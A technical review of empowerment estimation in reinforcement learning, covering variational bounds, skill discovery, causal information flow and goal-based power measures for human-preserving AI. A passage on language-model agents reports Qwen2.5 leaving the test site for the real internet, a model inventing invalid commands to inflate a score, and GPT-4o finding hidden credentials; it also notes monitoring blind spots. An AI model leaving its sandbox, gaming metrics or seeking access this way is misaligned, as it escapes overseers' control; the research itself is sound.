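The calculations so far start from known transition probabilities. An agent that doesn't know them, or whose world is too large for a table of policies, can still estimate its closed-loop empowerment by trying out policies and recording where they lead. In 2016, Gregor and colleagues showed how to do this with a lower bound on empowerment, which later methods for learning skills also use.

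### A lower bound from guessing

Suppose an agent picks an option $\Omega$ at random, follows its policy and ends in state $S_f$. The mutual information between the option and the final state is

$$I(\Omega;S_f\mid s_0)=H(\Omega\mid s_0)-H(\Omega\mid S_f,s_0).$$

The agent knows $H(\Omega\mid s_0)$, because it sets the probabilities of its own options. The other term depends on how likely each option is given the final state, and finding that exactly would take the outcome probabilities of every option. Gregor and colleagues train a second model to guess it. This decoder, $q(\Omega\mid s_0,s_f)$, looks at where the agent started and ended and gives each option a probability. Putting the decoder's probabilities in place of the true ones gives the estimate

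$$I^{\mathrm{VB}}=\mathbb E\big[\log_2 q(\Omega\mid s_0,S_f)-\log_2 p(\Omega\mid s_0)\big].$$

The true information exceeds this estimate by the average relative entropy between the correct probabilities and the decoder's. Relative entropy is never negative, so the estimate is a lower bound, and it is exact when the decoder's probabilities are correct. The bound is called "variational" because training searches for the decoder $q$ that maximizes it.

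The noisy switch has two options, "end with it on" and "end with it off", each of which succeeds 90% of the time. A decoder that assigns 90% probability to the option matching the final state gives the correct 0.531 bits. One that assigns 99% gives 0.323 bits, because it assigns only 1% to the true option when that option fails, and one that always assigns 50% to each gives zero.

A low estimate can come from a poor decoder, but also from options that are worse than the best ones available. If half-trained policies leave the switch in the intended state only 70% of the time, even a perfect decoder gives an estimate of only 0.119 bits. With 30 options, the estimate also can't exceed $\log_2 30=4.91$ bits, even if the agent's true empowerment is higher.

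### Learning with explicit options

Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022), in *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, set out the original algorithm as a loop:

1. In state $s_0$, draw an option $\Omega$ from the current probabilities $p(\Omega\mid s_0)$.
2. Follow the option's policy until it chooses to stop, in state $s_f$.
3. Train the decoder to give $\Omega$ a higher probability when it sees $s_0$ and $s_f$.
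4. Compute the reward $r=\log_2 q(\Omega\mid s_0,s_f)-\log_2 p(\Omega\mid s_0)$.
5. Use any reinforcement learning method to change the policy so that $r$ increases.
6. Make the option more likely if $r$ was higher than usual for $s_0$, and less likely if it was lower.
7. Start again from $s_f$.

The "usual" reward in step 6 is a running prediction of $r$ for each starting state. The average of $r$ is the lower bound, so this prediction is also the empowerment estimate. (The derivation in Gregor and colleagues' appendix has a stray minus sign, which would make the agent choose its best options less often.) The loop does not require the transition probabilities.

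The policy earns a high reward for ending in a state from which its option can be inferred, so different options come to end in different places. Gregor and colleagues tested this with 30 equally likely options on a grid where the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after one step in five. After training, the agent went to a different, compact area of the grid under each option and stayed near it despite the pushes.

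The algorithm worked with linear models and a small set of options but failed with neural networks, unless the researchers alternated between training the policy with the reward fixed and updating the reward with the policy fixed. It also discouraged exploration. In a state where the decoder reliably identifies the option, the agent in the 30-option example earns nearly 4.91 bits. In a new state, the reward is zero if the decoder assigns every option equal probability, and $-5.06$ bits if it assigns the correct option a probability of 0.001. The agent therefore learns to stay where the decoder already identifies its options, so the estimate can miss large areas that the agent could reach.

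Božić and colleagues don't see this as a fault in the objective. They argue that an empowered agent should count only the influence it can perceive, and has no reason to prefer unfamiliar states. The omission still matters, though, when estimating what the agent *could* do.

Later algorithms made training more stable by fixing the option probabilities, and some gave the decoder every state along the way. Božić and colleagues tested one of these algorithms, Diversity Is All You Need, with 50 options. In a simulated one-legged hopper, it found several ways of hopping. In Half Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, the options held static poses for whole episodes, some with the robot lying on its back. The decoder could easily distinguish these poses, so the algorithm still scored well on its own objective.

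The hopper's episodes end when it falls, so fallen poses can't serve as messages, whereas Half Cheetah's episodes continue after a fall. Božić and colleagues suggest that switching options within an episode, as the 2016 loop does, would help because options started from a hopeless position would earn little reward, but they didn't run that comparison.

### The trap grid

Gregor and colleagues built a small grid world to show what goes wrong when an agent measures its empowerment with fixed action sequences. A narrow corridor leads into an open square whose cells alternate in colour like a chessboard. On cells of one colour, only left and right are safe, and on the other, only up and down. Any other action sends the agent to a trap in the corner, where it has a small chance of escaping at each step. A safe move sometimes leaves the agent where it is.

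An agent that looks at its position always knows which moves are safe, but a blind agent loses track of the colour as soon as one move fails. If moves fail one time in ten, the blind agent's safest plan away from the walls is to alternate between horizontal and vertical moves. Its chance of avoiding the trap for $n$ steps is then $0.9^{n-1}$, which is 59% for six steps and 14% for twenty.

Gregor and colleagues computed exact open-loop empowerment for one to six steps with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The values were low in the square and fell as the action sequences grew longer, so an agent guided by them would prefer to sit in the corridor. In contrast, the learned closed-loop options reached different places inside the square without falling into the trap. This compares exact open-loop values with learned behaviour, because nobody computed exact closed-loop values for this world, but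 it still shows that the open-loop score steers the agent away from a place where it has many options.

Measured in bits, closed-loop empowerment in the square grows logarithmically with option length, as on the open grid, so doubling the length adds about 2 bits. The paper also states that this empowerment grows quadratically, but that describes the number of cells the agent can reach.

### Options without an index

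To make training easier, Gregor and colleagues dropped the explicit option and let the sequence of choices stand in for it. One policy, $p$, acts on the history so far. The decoder $q$ sees the same history and also the final observation, and it guesses each action. The total reward is

$$R=\sum_t \log_2\frac{q(a_t\mid \text{history}_t,\,s_f)}{p(a_t\mid\text{history}_t)}.$$

An action earns a reward if knowing the final state makes that action more probable. Even random behaviour leads to different final states, so the decoder that estimates this probability can learn from the start. The estimate of empowerment is also not limited by a preset number of options.

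In a 25-by-25 grid with four rooms and no noise, the agent reached an average of 6.0 nats over 25 steps. A nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information, about 1.44 bits, so 6.0 nats corresponds to about 403 distinguishable final states. The agent's paths went straight through the narrow doors, which random walks rarely do. In a six-by-six grid with three blocks to push, the estimate was 7.1 nats over 15 steps, or about 1,200 states.

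In another environment, the agent saw two handwritten digits. Each action could raise or lower either digit by one, wrapping around, and the environment then drew a random image of each digit. There are $60{,}000^2$ possible pairs of images but only 100 pairs of digits, and the agent could reach any of these within ten actions. Its empowerment estimate corresponded to 99.5 states, so the estimate excluded the variation in images that the agent couldn't control.

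Gregor and colleagues then compared agents with and without feedback in grids where the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after each step. The open-loop agent used the same algorithm but received only the starting and final states. The table gives the approximate number of final states each agent could distinguish.

| World | Steps | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 6 by 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
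| Open, 6 by 6 | 12 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Open, 10 by 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open, 10 by 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, 9 by 9 | 9 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Four rooms, 15 by 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, 25 by 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

In the largest world, feedback raised the estimate from 2.23 to 5.52 bits. The gap widens with the size of the world because an agent without feedback accumulates errors over more steps. These figures are estimates from trained networks, not exact capacities. It is also unclear what the implicit-option reward measures when transitions are random.

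### What the implicit reward leaves out

Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, argues that the implicit-option algorithm goes wrong when transitions are random. Kwon treats the option as the complete trajectory, with its states as well as its actions. The information between that trajectory and the final state has two parts. One is the reward above, and the other comes from the transitions:

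$$\sum_t \log_2\frac{p(s_{t+1}\mid \text{history}_t,a_t,s_f)}{p(s_{t+1}\mid\text{history}_t,a_t)}.$$

In a deterministic world, both probabilities are 1 and the term vanishes. Suppose instead that the only way to a far room is through a door that opens half the time. If the agent ended up in the room, the door must have opened, so the ratio is $1/0.5$ and the transition contributes 1 bit. The original reward omits that bit. The omissions add up over a long path, and Kwon found that the uncorrected agent tended not to reach distant states.

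The correction adds the missing term to the reward. It requires two more learned models, one that predicts the next state from the history and action, and another that also uses the final state as an input. The simplest version requires the number of states to be known. Otherwise, Kwon adds a little noise to each state and fits the predictions with a mixture of Gaussians.

All the versions reached the maximum in small deterministic worlds. When Kwon made the moves unreliable, for example by reversing 30% of them on a line, the original algorithm settled below the maximum, while the corrected ones reached it. In a 15-by-15 grid with 35 rooms, where moves failed 30% of the time, the original missed the far rooms and the bell-curve version visited all of them. When a task reward of 100 was added for one room, only the corrected agent found the best strategy.

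The correction improves coverage, but it changes what the algorithm measures. A complete trajectory includes its own final state, so the mutual information between the two is the entropy of the final state, $H(S_f\mid s_0)$, which includes variation due to chance as well as variation due to the agent's choices.

The original reward measures something different. With a perfect decoder and two steps, its average exactly equals Capdepuy's formula for final-state output, in which the receiver is given the middle state. The next table compares the best value of each quantity, in bits, in three small worlds from earlier sections.

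| World | Original reward | Kwon's correction | Policies to final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss sets the lamp, whatever the agent presses | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Noisy switch, one step | 0.531 | 1 | 0.531 |
| Three middle states, left or right | 1 | 1.585 | 0.667 |

Kwon's measure gives one bit for a lamp that the agent can't influence. In the world of handwritten digits, it would count the random choice of image and could reach nearly 32 bits, although the agent controls only 6.64 bits. The original reward is closer to closed-loop empowerment than Kwon's measure is.

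But the original reward can also be too high, because its decoder receives the intermediate states. With a perfect decoder, the reward's maximum is at least the capacity from policies to the final state, whatever the horizon.

This affects the noisy-grid table, where the open-loop figures are lower bounds on open-loop empowerment, but the closed-loop figures apparently come from the implicit-option reward and so aren't guaranteed to be lower bounds. The true closed-loop advantage in the largest world may therefore be less than tenfold. The explicit-option algorithm doesn't have this problem, because its decoder receives only the start and end states.

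### Finding the states with the most skills

An agent that seeks empowerment has to estimate it for many starting states, not just one, and then reach those with the highest estimates. In October 2026, Ji and colleagues presented Skills Estimate Empowerment, a method for doing both in larger worlds.

A skill here is a vector $z$ that the agent draws from a uniform distribution and then holds fixed. The skill policy chooses each action from $z$, the current state and the state $s_0$ where the skill began. Empowerment is the maximum of $I(Z;S_+\mid s_0)$ over such policies, where $S_+$ is the state at a random discounted time. *The Geometry of Empowerment* proves that fixing a uniform distribution does not lower this maximum, even when reaching it requires using behaviours with unequal probabilities, because the policy can assign more values of $z$ to some behaviours than to others. To use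 one behaviour 80% of the time, for example, it assigns that behaviour to 80% of the possible values of $z$.

The method trains two policies together. In each episode:

1. The potential policy acts first, for 100 steps in the experiments, and takes the agent to some state $s_0$.
2. The agent draws a random skill and follows the skill policy for the rest of the episode.
3. A classifier learns to pick out the true skill from random alternatives, given $s_0$ and a later state.
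4. The skill policy receives the classifier's score as its reward, so it learns behaviour that makes skills easy to identify.
5. The expected score from $s_0$, averaged over eight random skills, is the empowerment estimate there. The potential policy receives this as *its* reward.

The potential policy therefore learns to reach states where the agent can do many distinguishable things, and the skills then carry them out. Switching between the two within an episode was necessary in several tasks. When Ji and colleagues trained both policies from the same starting state, the skills had no training in the states that the potential policy had to evaluate.

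#### Why the estimate is a lower bound

The classifier plays the part of the decoder, so its average score can't exceed the information that the current skills carry, and no set of skills can carry more than the maximum. With $\hat{\mathcal E}$ for the estimate,

$$\hat{\mathcal E}(s_0)\le I(Z;S_+\mid s_0)\le\mathcal E(s_0).$$

Ji and colleagues also prove that alternating between fitting the classifier perfectly and improving the skill policy never lowers the information. They acknowledge that these conditions fail when neural networks approximate the classifier and the policy.

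The inequality can also fail in practice. The score is a lower bound only if a normalising term is subtracted from it. This term compares the true skill with 1,023 random ones and limits the score to $\log_2 1024=10$ bits. Because the term discourages exploration, training starts without it, introduces it gradually and applies it in full only for the last fifth, so earlier scores aren't estimates of a lower bound. A second network predicts the expected score and may overestimate it. In the continuous tasks, the method also reuses old experience by relabelling it with whichever skill would have suited it best. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces bias, and favourable labels can inflate the predictions.

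#### The choice of what counts

Ji and colleagues give the classifier only selected variables, so a skill counts as different only if it changes those variables. The policies still receive the full observation. The table lists the four settings.

| Task | What the classifier sees | Where the potential policy goes | What the skills do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (a four-legged robot in an arena) | all 42 variables | the centre of the arena | walk off in different directions |
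| AntSoccer (the same robot and a ball) | 2 coordinates of the ball | the ball | kick or dribble it in different directions |
| BuilderBench (a gripper and three cubes) | 9 coordinates of the cubes | behind the cubes | knock them in different directions |
| Craftax-Classic (a survival and crafting game) | 12 inventory counts | collects materials and makes tools | mine, build and make more tools |

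The same robot goes to the middle of the arena or to the ball, depending on what counts as an outcome. In the game, Ji and colleagues left health, hunger and thirst out of the outcome because an agent that could control them precisely might learn skills that damage its own health. In the continuous tasks, they added noise to the classifier's input so that tiny movements didn't count as messages.

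These choices put some of the designer's knowledge into the measure. The game scores an agent by its achievements, and several of these, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, change the inventory. An agent that learns to vary its inventory will earn some achievements even though it never sees the score.

#### Results

In Craftax-Classic, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements per episode after a billion steps. Ji and colleagues report that the best previous method for exploring without external rewards unlocked about 5.5 after the same amount of training. The agent made tools, fought zombies and skeletons, and, early in training, built shelters out of plants and crafting tables. Agents rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft.

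In AntSoccer, the method moved the ball to 539 of the arena's 576 squares during training. With a more flexible classifier, the ball reached only 280 squares, and the skills barely moved it. In the full Ant task, the same classifier gave a higher estimate of empowerment even though the robot covered less ground, because it had learned to treat trivial differences as significant.

The game showed a similar mismatch. Without the normalising term, the agent unlocked more than nine achievements, its best result, but its scores were no longer bounds on empowerment. With the term at full strength from the start, it unlocked far fewer. Achievements are therefore evidence that the agent learned useful behaviour, but only indirect evidence that the estimates are accurate, and no exact values exist for worlds of this size to check them against.

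For comparison, Ji and colleagues ran two methods that estimate open-loop empowerment in the three robot tasks. One predicts a sequence of 30 actions from the states before and after it. The other, LatentGCE, learns a simplified version of the world in which a sequence of 100 actions affects later states through a linear Gaussian channel. Neither method reliably took the robot to the centre of the arena or kept it near the ball. In BuilderBench, the robot disturbed the cubes under both methods but didn't stay with them. When the robot trained with LatentGCE did reach the ball, it kicked the ball into a corner, where there is less to do with it.

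The advantage of closed-loop empowerment here may not come from feedback alone, because the methods also differ in their networks, horizons and training. Ji and colleagues had to write parts of both baselines because no complete public code existed. A fairer test of feedback would compare their method with a version whose skill policy can't see any state after $s_0$.

### Language-model agents

Another line of work asks how much influence an existing agent exerts, without training it to exert more. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure this for language models that browse websites or call software tools. Their channel runs from the agent's current action to a state at a random discounted time later, while the agent continues with its own policy:

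$$\mathcal E(\pi)=\mathbb E_{S_t}\big[I(A_t;S_+\mid S_t)\big].$$

The agent has feedback because its later actions may respond to what happens. But the measure treats only the current action as the channel's input, and it doesn't maximise over the ways the agent could act. It therefore gives effective empowerment under the agent's existing policy rather than a channel capacity. An agent whose state fully determines its action scores zero, as does the agent that always keeps the switch on.

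States described in text are hard to count because different texts, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", can describe the same state. Song and colleagues convert each text into a list of numbers that captures its meaning. They then train two models to score how well a later state fits the present one, and one of the models also takes the action into account. The estimate is the difference between the two scores, averaged over many episodes. Each score comes from a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a bound, and it can be negative.

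In text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where direct counting was possible, the learned estimates ranked states much as the true values did, with rank correlations from 0.80 to 0.94. When Song and colleagues randomly rephrased the descriptions, counting became unreliable, but the learned estimates stayed accurate. When the models were not told to reason before acting, their effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle, and they reached fewer goals.

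On WebArena, a set of realistic browsing tasks, they tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5, all older models. Estimated empowerment rose with task performance in three of the four kinds of website, but across all of them together the rank correlation was only 0.39. The exceptions are informative:

- On the shopping site, performance depended on reasoning about prices, and empowerment made no difference.
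- On the discussion forum, Qwen2.5 left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its attempts. It reached many different pages, scored highly and failed the tasks.
- In a retail customer-service test, the smallest model scored highest because it invented invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message.

In the last two cases, the agents did influence what happened next, and the measure correctly reflected this. Whether to count an error message as an outcome is the same kind of choice as whether to count a robot's ball or its joints.

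Song and colleagues also looked for moments when an agent gains access to more of its environment. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid credentials and $-0.094$ bits when it typed invalid ones. No task reward distinguished the two cases, which suggests that the measure could help people monitor agents for gains in access.

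Such a monitor would miss anything the agent does as a fixed habit. If an agent always typed the right password when it saw the login page, its exact score for doing so would be zero, even though the password would still open the site.

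## What the capacity says about causal control

Whether a score of zero for always typing the right password is a mistake depends on what empowerment measures about cause and effect.

### Setting a variable and observing it

Two things can share information without either affecting the other. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, separate correlation from causation by means of interventions. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, replacing whatever normally determines it and leaving every other mechanism as it was. Write $p_{\hat x}$ for the distribution of $Y$ after someone sets $X$ to $x$, and $p_x$ for its distribution after someone merely observes $x$. The information flow from $X$ to $Y$ is

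$$I(X\to Y)=\sum_x p(x)\,D(p_{\hat x}\,\|\,\bar p),$$

where $D$ is relative entropy and $\bar p$ is the average of the distributions $p_{\hat x}$, weighted by $p(x)$.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) points out that removing the hats turns this into ordinary mutual information.

Ay and Polani illustrate the difference with a diamond-shaped network. A fair coin toss sets $W$ to 0 or 1, and $X$ and $Y$ both copy it. $Z$ is the exclusive-or of $X$ and $Y$, so it is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Since they always agree, $Z$ is always 0.

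| Pair | Correlation (bits) | Information flow (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ and $Y$ | 1 | 0 |
| $W$ and $Z$, given $Y$ | 0 | 1 |

Setting $X$ does nothing to $Y$, even though the two match perfectly. $W$ and $Z$ look unrelated, but if someone holds $Y$ fixed, setting $W$ changes $Z$.

An agent's empowerment depends on what stays fixed. If $Y$ keeps copying $W$, an agent that controls $W$ has no empowerment over $Z$, because its effects along the two paths cancel. If someone holds $Y$ at a known value instead, the same agent has 1 bit of empowerment over $Z$.

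In another example, two machines show opposite digits and swap them at every step. Either each machine copies the other, or each inverts its own digit regardless of the other's. Both cases produce the same sequences, so we cannot tell them apart by analyzing the sequences. The information flow is 1 bit per step if the machines copy each other and zero if each inverts its own digit.

Information flow still depends on $p(x)$, how often $X$ normally takes each value. Suppose $Z$ copies $X$ when $X$ and $Y$ agree, and a coin toss decides $Z$ when they differ. With $Y$ held fixed, the flow from $X$ to $Z$ is 0.31 bits if $X$ takes its two values equally often, as it does in the network. Capacity instead uses the frequencies that maximize the flow, which raises the value to 0.32 bits. It therefore depends only on the mechanism, and would stay the same even if $X$ were nearly always 0.

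*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) points out that intervening in a system disturbs it, so it is unclear how far any measure based on intervention describes the flow of information in the undisturbed system. Ay and Polani compare the method to putting dye in a river. A little dye reveals the normal flow of water because flows of matter add up, whereas flows of information don't. This problem matters for explaining what an agent did, but it matters less for empowerment, which concerns what would happen if the agent acted differently.

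### Intervening on a policy

Closed-loop empowerment sets an agent's policy rather than its actions, because actions we set directly would no longer respond to the agent's observations, which would remove the feedback we want to study. The intervention overrides whatever would have led the agent to choose a policy, but its actions still respond to its observations according to the policy we set. Closed-loop empowerment therefore depends on the agent's sensor as well as its surroundings.

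The definition needs no hats to mark interventions, because the agent picks its policy at random, independently of everything else. Nothing can affect both the policy and the outcome, so the outcome's probabilities are the same whether the policy is observed or set. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) also relies on the fact that independent noise always has a causal relation to other variables.

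The directed information that an actual agent generates isn't guaranteed to measure causal control because, as *Direct and Indirect Effects* notes, its definition involves no intervention. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a man takes an umbrella whenever a perfectly accurate forecast predicts rain. If the record contains only umbrellas and weather, the directed information from umbrellas to weather is 1 bit per day. His empowerment over the weather is zero, because making him take the umbrella or leave it at home doesn't change whether it rains. The maximum of directed information avoids this error if the transition probabilities describe what happens when someone *sets* the action. Anyone who estimates those probabilities from recorded behaviour has to include whatever affects both the actions and the outcomes, such as the forecast.

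Setting the policy also assumes that the agent can carry out every policy in the set and that other agents' policies stay fixed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compute a person's empowerment while holding an AI system's policy fixed. If that policy is to obey, whatever the system does at the person's request counts fully toward the person's empowerment, even if the system could later change its policy.

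### Influence available and influence exercised

Klyubin and colleagues (2005) described empowerment as an agent's potential to change the world, which may differ from the change it makes. At the extreme, the agent that keeps the noisy switch on has empowerment at every step but generates no directed information.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that any agent that pursues one known goal by a deterministic policy in a world it can see generates no directed information, because an observer can predict all its actions. If the observer doesn't know the goal, all the directed information is information about the goal. For example, suppose an agent has one action at the switch and is equally likely to want it on or off. The directed information is 0.531 bits, but it falls to zero once the observer learns what the agent wants, even though the agent and the switch behave as before.

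The zero is correct for a measure of a single fixed behaviour. Suppose a second switch ignores the agent and comes on 90% of the time by itself. An agent that flips the switch whenever it is off, and otherwise leaves it alone, produces the same record of actions and states with this switch as with the noisy one. A measure that uses only this record has to give both switches the same value, and a positive value would wrongly imply that the agent influences the switch that ignores it. Telling the switches apart requires finding out what happens under another policy. Capacity includes that comparison, and is 0.531 bits per step for the noisy switch and zero for the one that ignores the agent.

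In ordinary usage and in engineering, an agent controls a variable if it can hold it near a target. The agent at the noisy switch does this well. If it did nothing, the switch would eventually be on half the time, with an entropy of 1 bit. The agent's policy reduces that entropy to 0.469 bits. Neither the empowerment of the state nor the directed information measures this success. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that pursuing a goal and maximising directed information are opposite activities, because an agent must vary its actions at random to maximise directed information. It is therefore safer to describe empowerment as the influence available to an agent than as the control it has.

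### A measure built on goals

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, which they consider a key part of power. They want an AI system to preserve and increase people's power without having to know what those people currently want. Their alternative draws on Amartya Sen's capability approach to welfare, which judges how well off people are by what they can do and be.

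A goal, in their measure, is a set of states that someone might want to reach. For each possible goal $g$, the capability $C_g(s)$ is the probability that the person would reach it from state $s$ if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. The calculation uses a model of how people behave, which can include their mistakes and what they expect others to do. Individual power combines the capabilities:

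$$W(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta>1.$$

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of requirements. Adding a goal the person can't reach must not change the result. A person's power in two unrelated situations must add up, which leads to the logarithm. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes must have more power than one who can choose only between two gambles, so $\zeta$ must exceed 1, and they favour $\zeta=2$.

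The table applies the measure to one action at a switch, with "on" and "off" as the possible goals and a person who makes no mistakes.

| Switch | Empowerment (bits) | Individual power, $\zeta=2$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 1 | 1 |
| Fails 10% of the time | 0.531 | 0.696 |
| Stays off whatever the person does | 0 | 0 |
| A fair coin decides | 0 | −1 |

Empowerment is zero whether the outcome is fixed or random, because the person has no influence in either case. Individual power is lower when the outcome is random than when it is fixed, because the person can't count on any outcome. Heitzig and Potham chose $\zeta=2$ partly so that individual power is as far below zero when the outcome is entirely random as it is above zero when the person has complete choice.

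The two measures also differ for people who make mistakes. Suppose an AI system decides how many options to offer someone, and each option leads to a different goal. The person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other given option. Empowerment always rises with the number of options, and reaches 6.64 bits for 100. With $\zeta=2$, individual power is 1.80 bits for 5 options, peaks at 2.40 bits for 19 and falls to 1.50 bits for 100, because the person picks the wrong option more often as the number grows. Even at the peak, they get what they want only 53% of the time. A larger $\zeta$ favours offering fewer options, so a designer who chooses $\zeta$ is deciding how much reliability a person should give up for variety.

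### From attaining goals to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig connected the two measures in November 2026. Their link is goal revelation, the mutual information between a person's goal $G$ and the resulting trajectory, or how much someone could learn about the goal by watching what happens. With $V_n(s)$ for closed-loop empowerment with trajectory output, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

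$$B(s)\le I(G;S_1,\ldots,S_n\mid s)\le I(A\to S\mid s)\le V_n(s).$$

Empowerment is the maximum directed information over all feedback policies, including the one the person actually follows, so the person's directed information can't exceed it. Goal revelation can't exceed directed information, because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions. Any difference between goal revelation and directed information comes from variation in the person's actions that the goal doesn't explain, such as random exploration.

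The floor $B(s)$ comes from a guessing argument. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely goals and no trajectory satisfies two of them. An observer can guess that the person wanted whichever goal the trajectory satisfied. If people fail to attain their goal with average probability $e$, the guess is wrong at most that often, and Fano's inequality, which relates errors in guessing to information, gives

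$$B=\log_2N-h(e)-e\log_2(N-1).$$

This floor applies when $e$ is at most $(N-1)/N$, the error rate of random guessing. For larger $e$, the floor is zero. When the capabilities include discounting or $\zeta$ exceeds 1, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues replace $e$ with $1-2^{W(s)}/N$, so the floor rises with individual power.

To attain each of four goals 90% of the time, for example, a person needs at least 1.37 bits of empowerment, regardless of their strategy. A person with low closed-loop empowerment therefore can't reliably attain many different goals, whatever the goals are.

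The limit is more useful when the output matches the goals. Suppose someone has ten steps at the noisy switch and wants it either on or off at the end. Empowerment with trajectory output is 5.31 bits, which doesn't restrict success at all, since two goals need at most 1 bit. The same argument works with policies as inputs and the final state as output. This closed-loop empowerment is 0.531 bits, which limits average success to 90%, exactly what the person can achieve. Open-loop empowerment is 0.008 bits, which would put the limit at about 55%, too low for someone who can see the switch while acting.

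### Influence without attainment

High empowerment gives no corresponding guarantee. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a world in which a person stands in a hub surrounded by four rooms, each a possible goal. The world also contains a board with seven switches that do not affect any goal. An AI system either lets the person operate the board but blocks the rooms, or opens the rooms and freezes the board. The person has three steps.

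| What the AI system allows | Closed-loop empowerment (bits) | Goals the person can attain | Goal revelation (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 9 | none | 0 |
| The rooms | 3.70 | all four | 2 |

A system that maximises the person's empowerment will choose the board. Adding switches or steps can make the board's lead arbitrarily large. Open-loop empowerment has the same values because this world is deterministic, so feedback doesn't cause the lead. Using the trajectory as the output doesn't cause it either, because the board still leads, 6 bits to 2.32, when the output is the final state.

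The example is artificial because the system can't offer the rooms and the board together. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is common, because human goals are few and coarse compared with everything in the world that could vary. People care whether a room is clean, but not where each speck of dust lies.

Goal revelation has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't measure whether the person gets what they want. Suppose two buttons serve two goals, and each button works 90% of the time and otherwise produces the same failure. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits, and it stays at 0.9 bits if someone swaps the wires, because the outcome still identifies the button and the button identifies the goal. But the person now never gets what they want, so both capabilities fall from 0.9 to 0, and the floor falls from 0.531 bits to 0. The swap doesn't change empowerment either,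 since it only relabels the inputs.

The person fails only while they keep pressing the old buttons. If they learned of the swap, they would succeed 90% of the time again. Empowerment therefore measures what a person who knew how the world worked could do, while capability also depends on what this person, or a model of them, would do. If the wires changed at random before every press and nobody could see how, both buttons would lead to each goal equally often, and empowerment would fall to zero too.

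Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a way to monitor how much power the users of a deployed AI system retain. It uses two averages from interaction records. $\bar P$ is the rate at which users attain the goal they are pursuing, and $\bar K$ is the average number of goals an outcome satisfies, wanted or not. Goal revelation is at least the relative entropy between a success rate of $\bar P$ and the chance rate $\bar K/N$, where $N$ is the number of possible goals. Because this is a bound on revelation, it can be positive even when users never succeed. With four goals, a system that always delivers one of the three unwanted ones scores 0.415 bits. Anyone monitoring the bound therefore also needs to check the success rate. The researchers advise against training a system to raise the score, because that would corrupt the measurement.

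### Agreement in random worlds

The board and the swapped wires show how far the measures can differ, but not how often they do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, a person took one of eight actions, which led with random probabilities to five outcomes. Any outcome could be the goal, and the person always chose the action most likely to attain it.

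The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Individual power, with $\zeta=1$, averaged 1.228 bits. It can exceed empowerment; only the floor derived from it has to be lower. Most of the remaining uncertainty about the goal came from noise in the outcomes, and only a little from different goals leading to the same action.

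Within an environment, empowerment and goal revelation ranked the states similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.58 for empowerment and the floor. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Two random choices among 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so the paper's comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. The state with the highest goal revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment, so even when these two measures picked different states, the picks usually ranked close together.

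This suggests that empowerment is a reasonable guide when a person might want any of the possible outcomes and knows what their actions do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues caution that they built both conditions into the simulation. Dropping either can eliminate the agreement.

### Restricting the outcome

Defenders of empowerment can reply that the board example uses the wrong output. If only the person's final location counts, the board gives 0 bits and the open rooms give $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits, so the system opens the rooms. The designer needs to know that location matters but not which room anyone prefers. This requires less knowledge than listing goals, and researchers who train robots to learn skills already restrict outputs in the same way.

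The restriction removes part of what made empowerment attractive. Klyubin and colleagues presented it as universal because it didn't depend on the task or on the "meaning" of actions and states. Deciding that rooms count and switches don't is a judgement about meaning. In their account, the agent's sensors determine which states count, which works for an organism whose sensors evolved to detect what affects it. This helps less here because the person can see the board clearly.

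A restricted output also hides any loss of influence over the variables left out. If the board turned out to control the heating, a system that counted only location would freeze it without lowering the score. The restriction doesn't solve the problems of swapped wires or menus too long to use, since both concern what people know and how they choose.

The capability-based measure requires a similar judgement. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of possible goals can distort the result, for example if it divides some goals into many more variations than others. To address this, they consider deriving the list from the world model, most simply by making every state a possible goal. In the board example, this would bring back the original problem, because the person can reach 64 states by operating the board and only five by moving between the hub and the rooms. Without discounting,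 individual power would be 6 bits for the board and 2.32 bits for the rooms. A hand-picked list avoids this problem, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI system trained to maximise capability can exploit the choice of goals.
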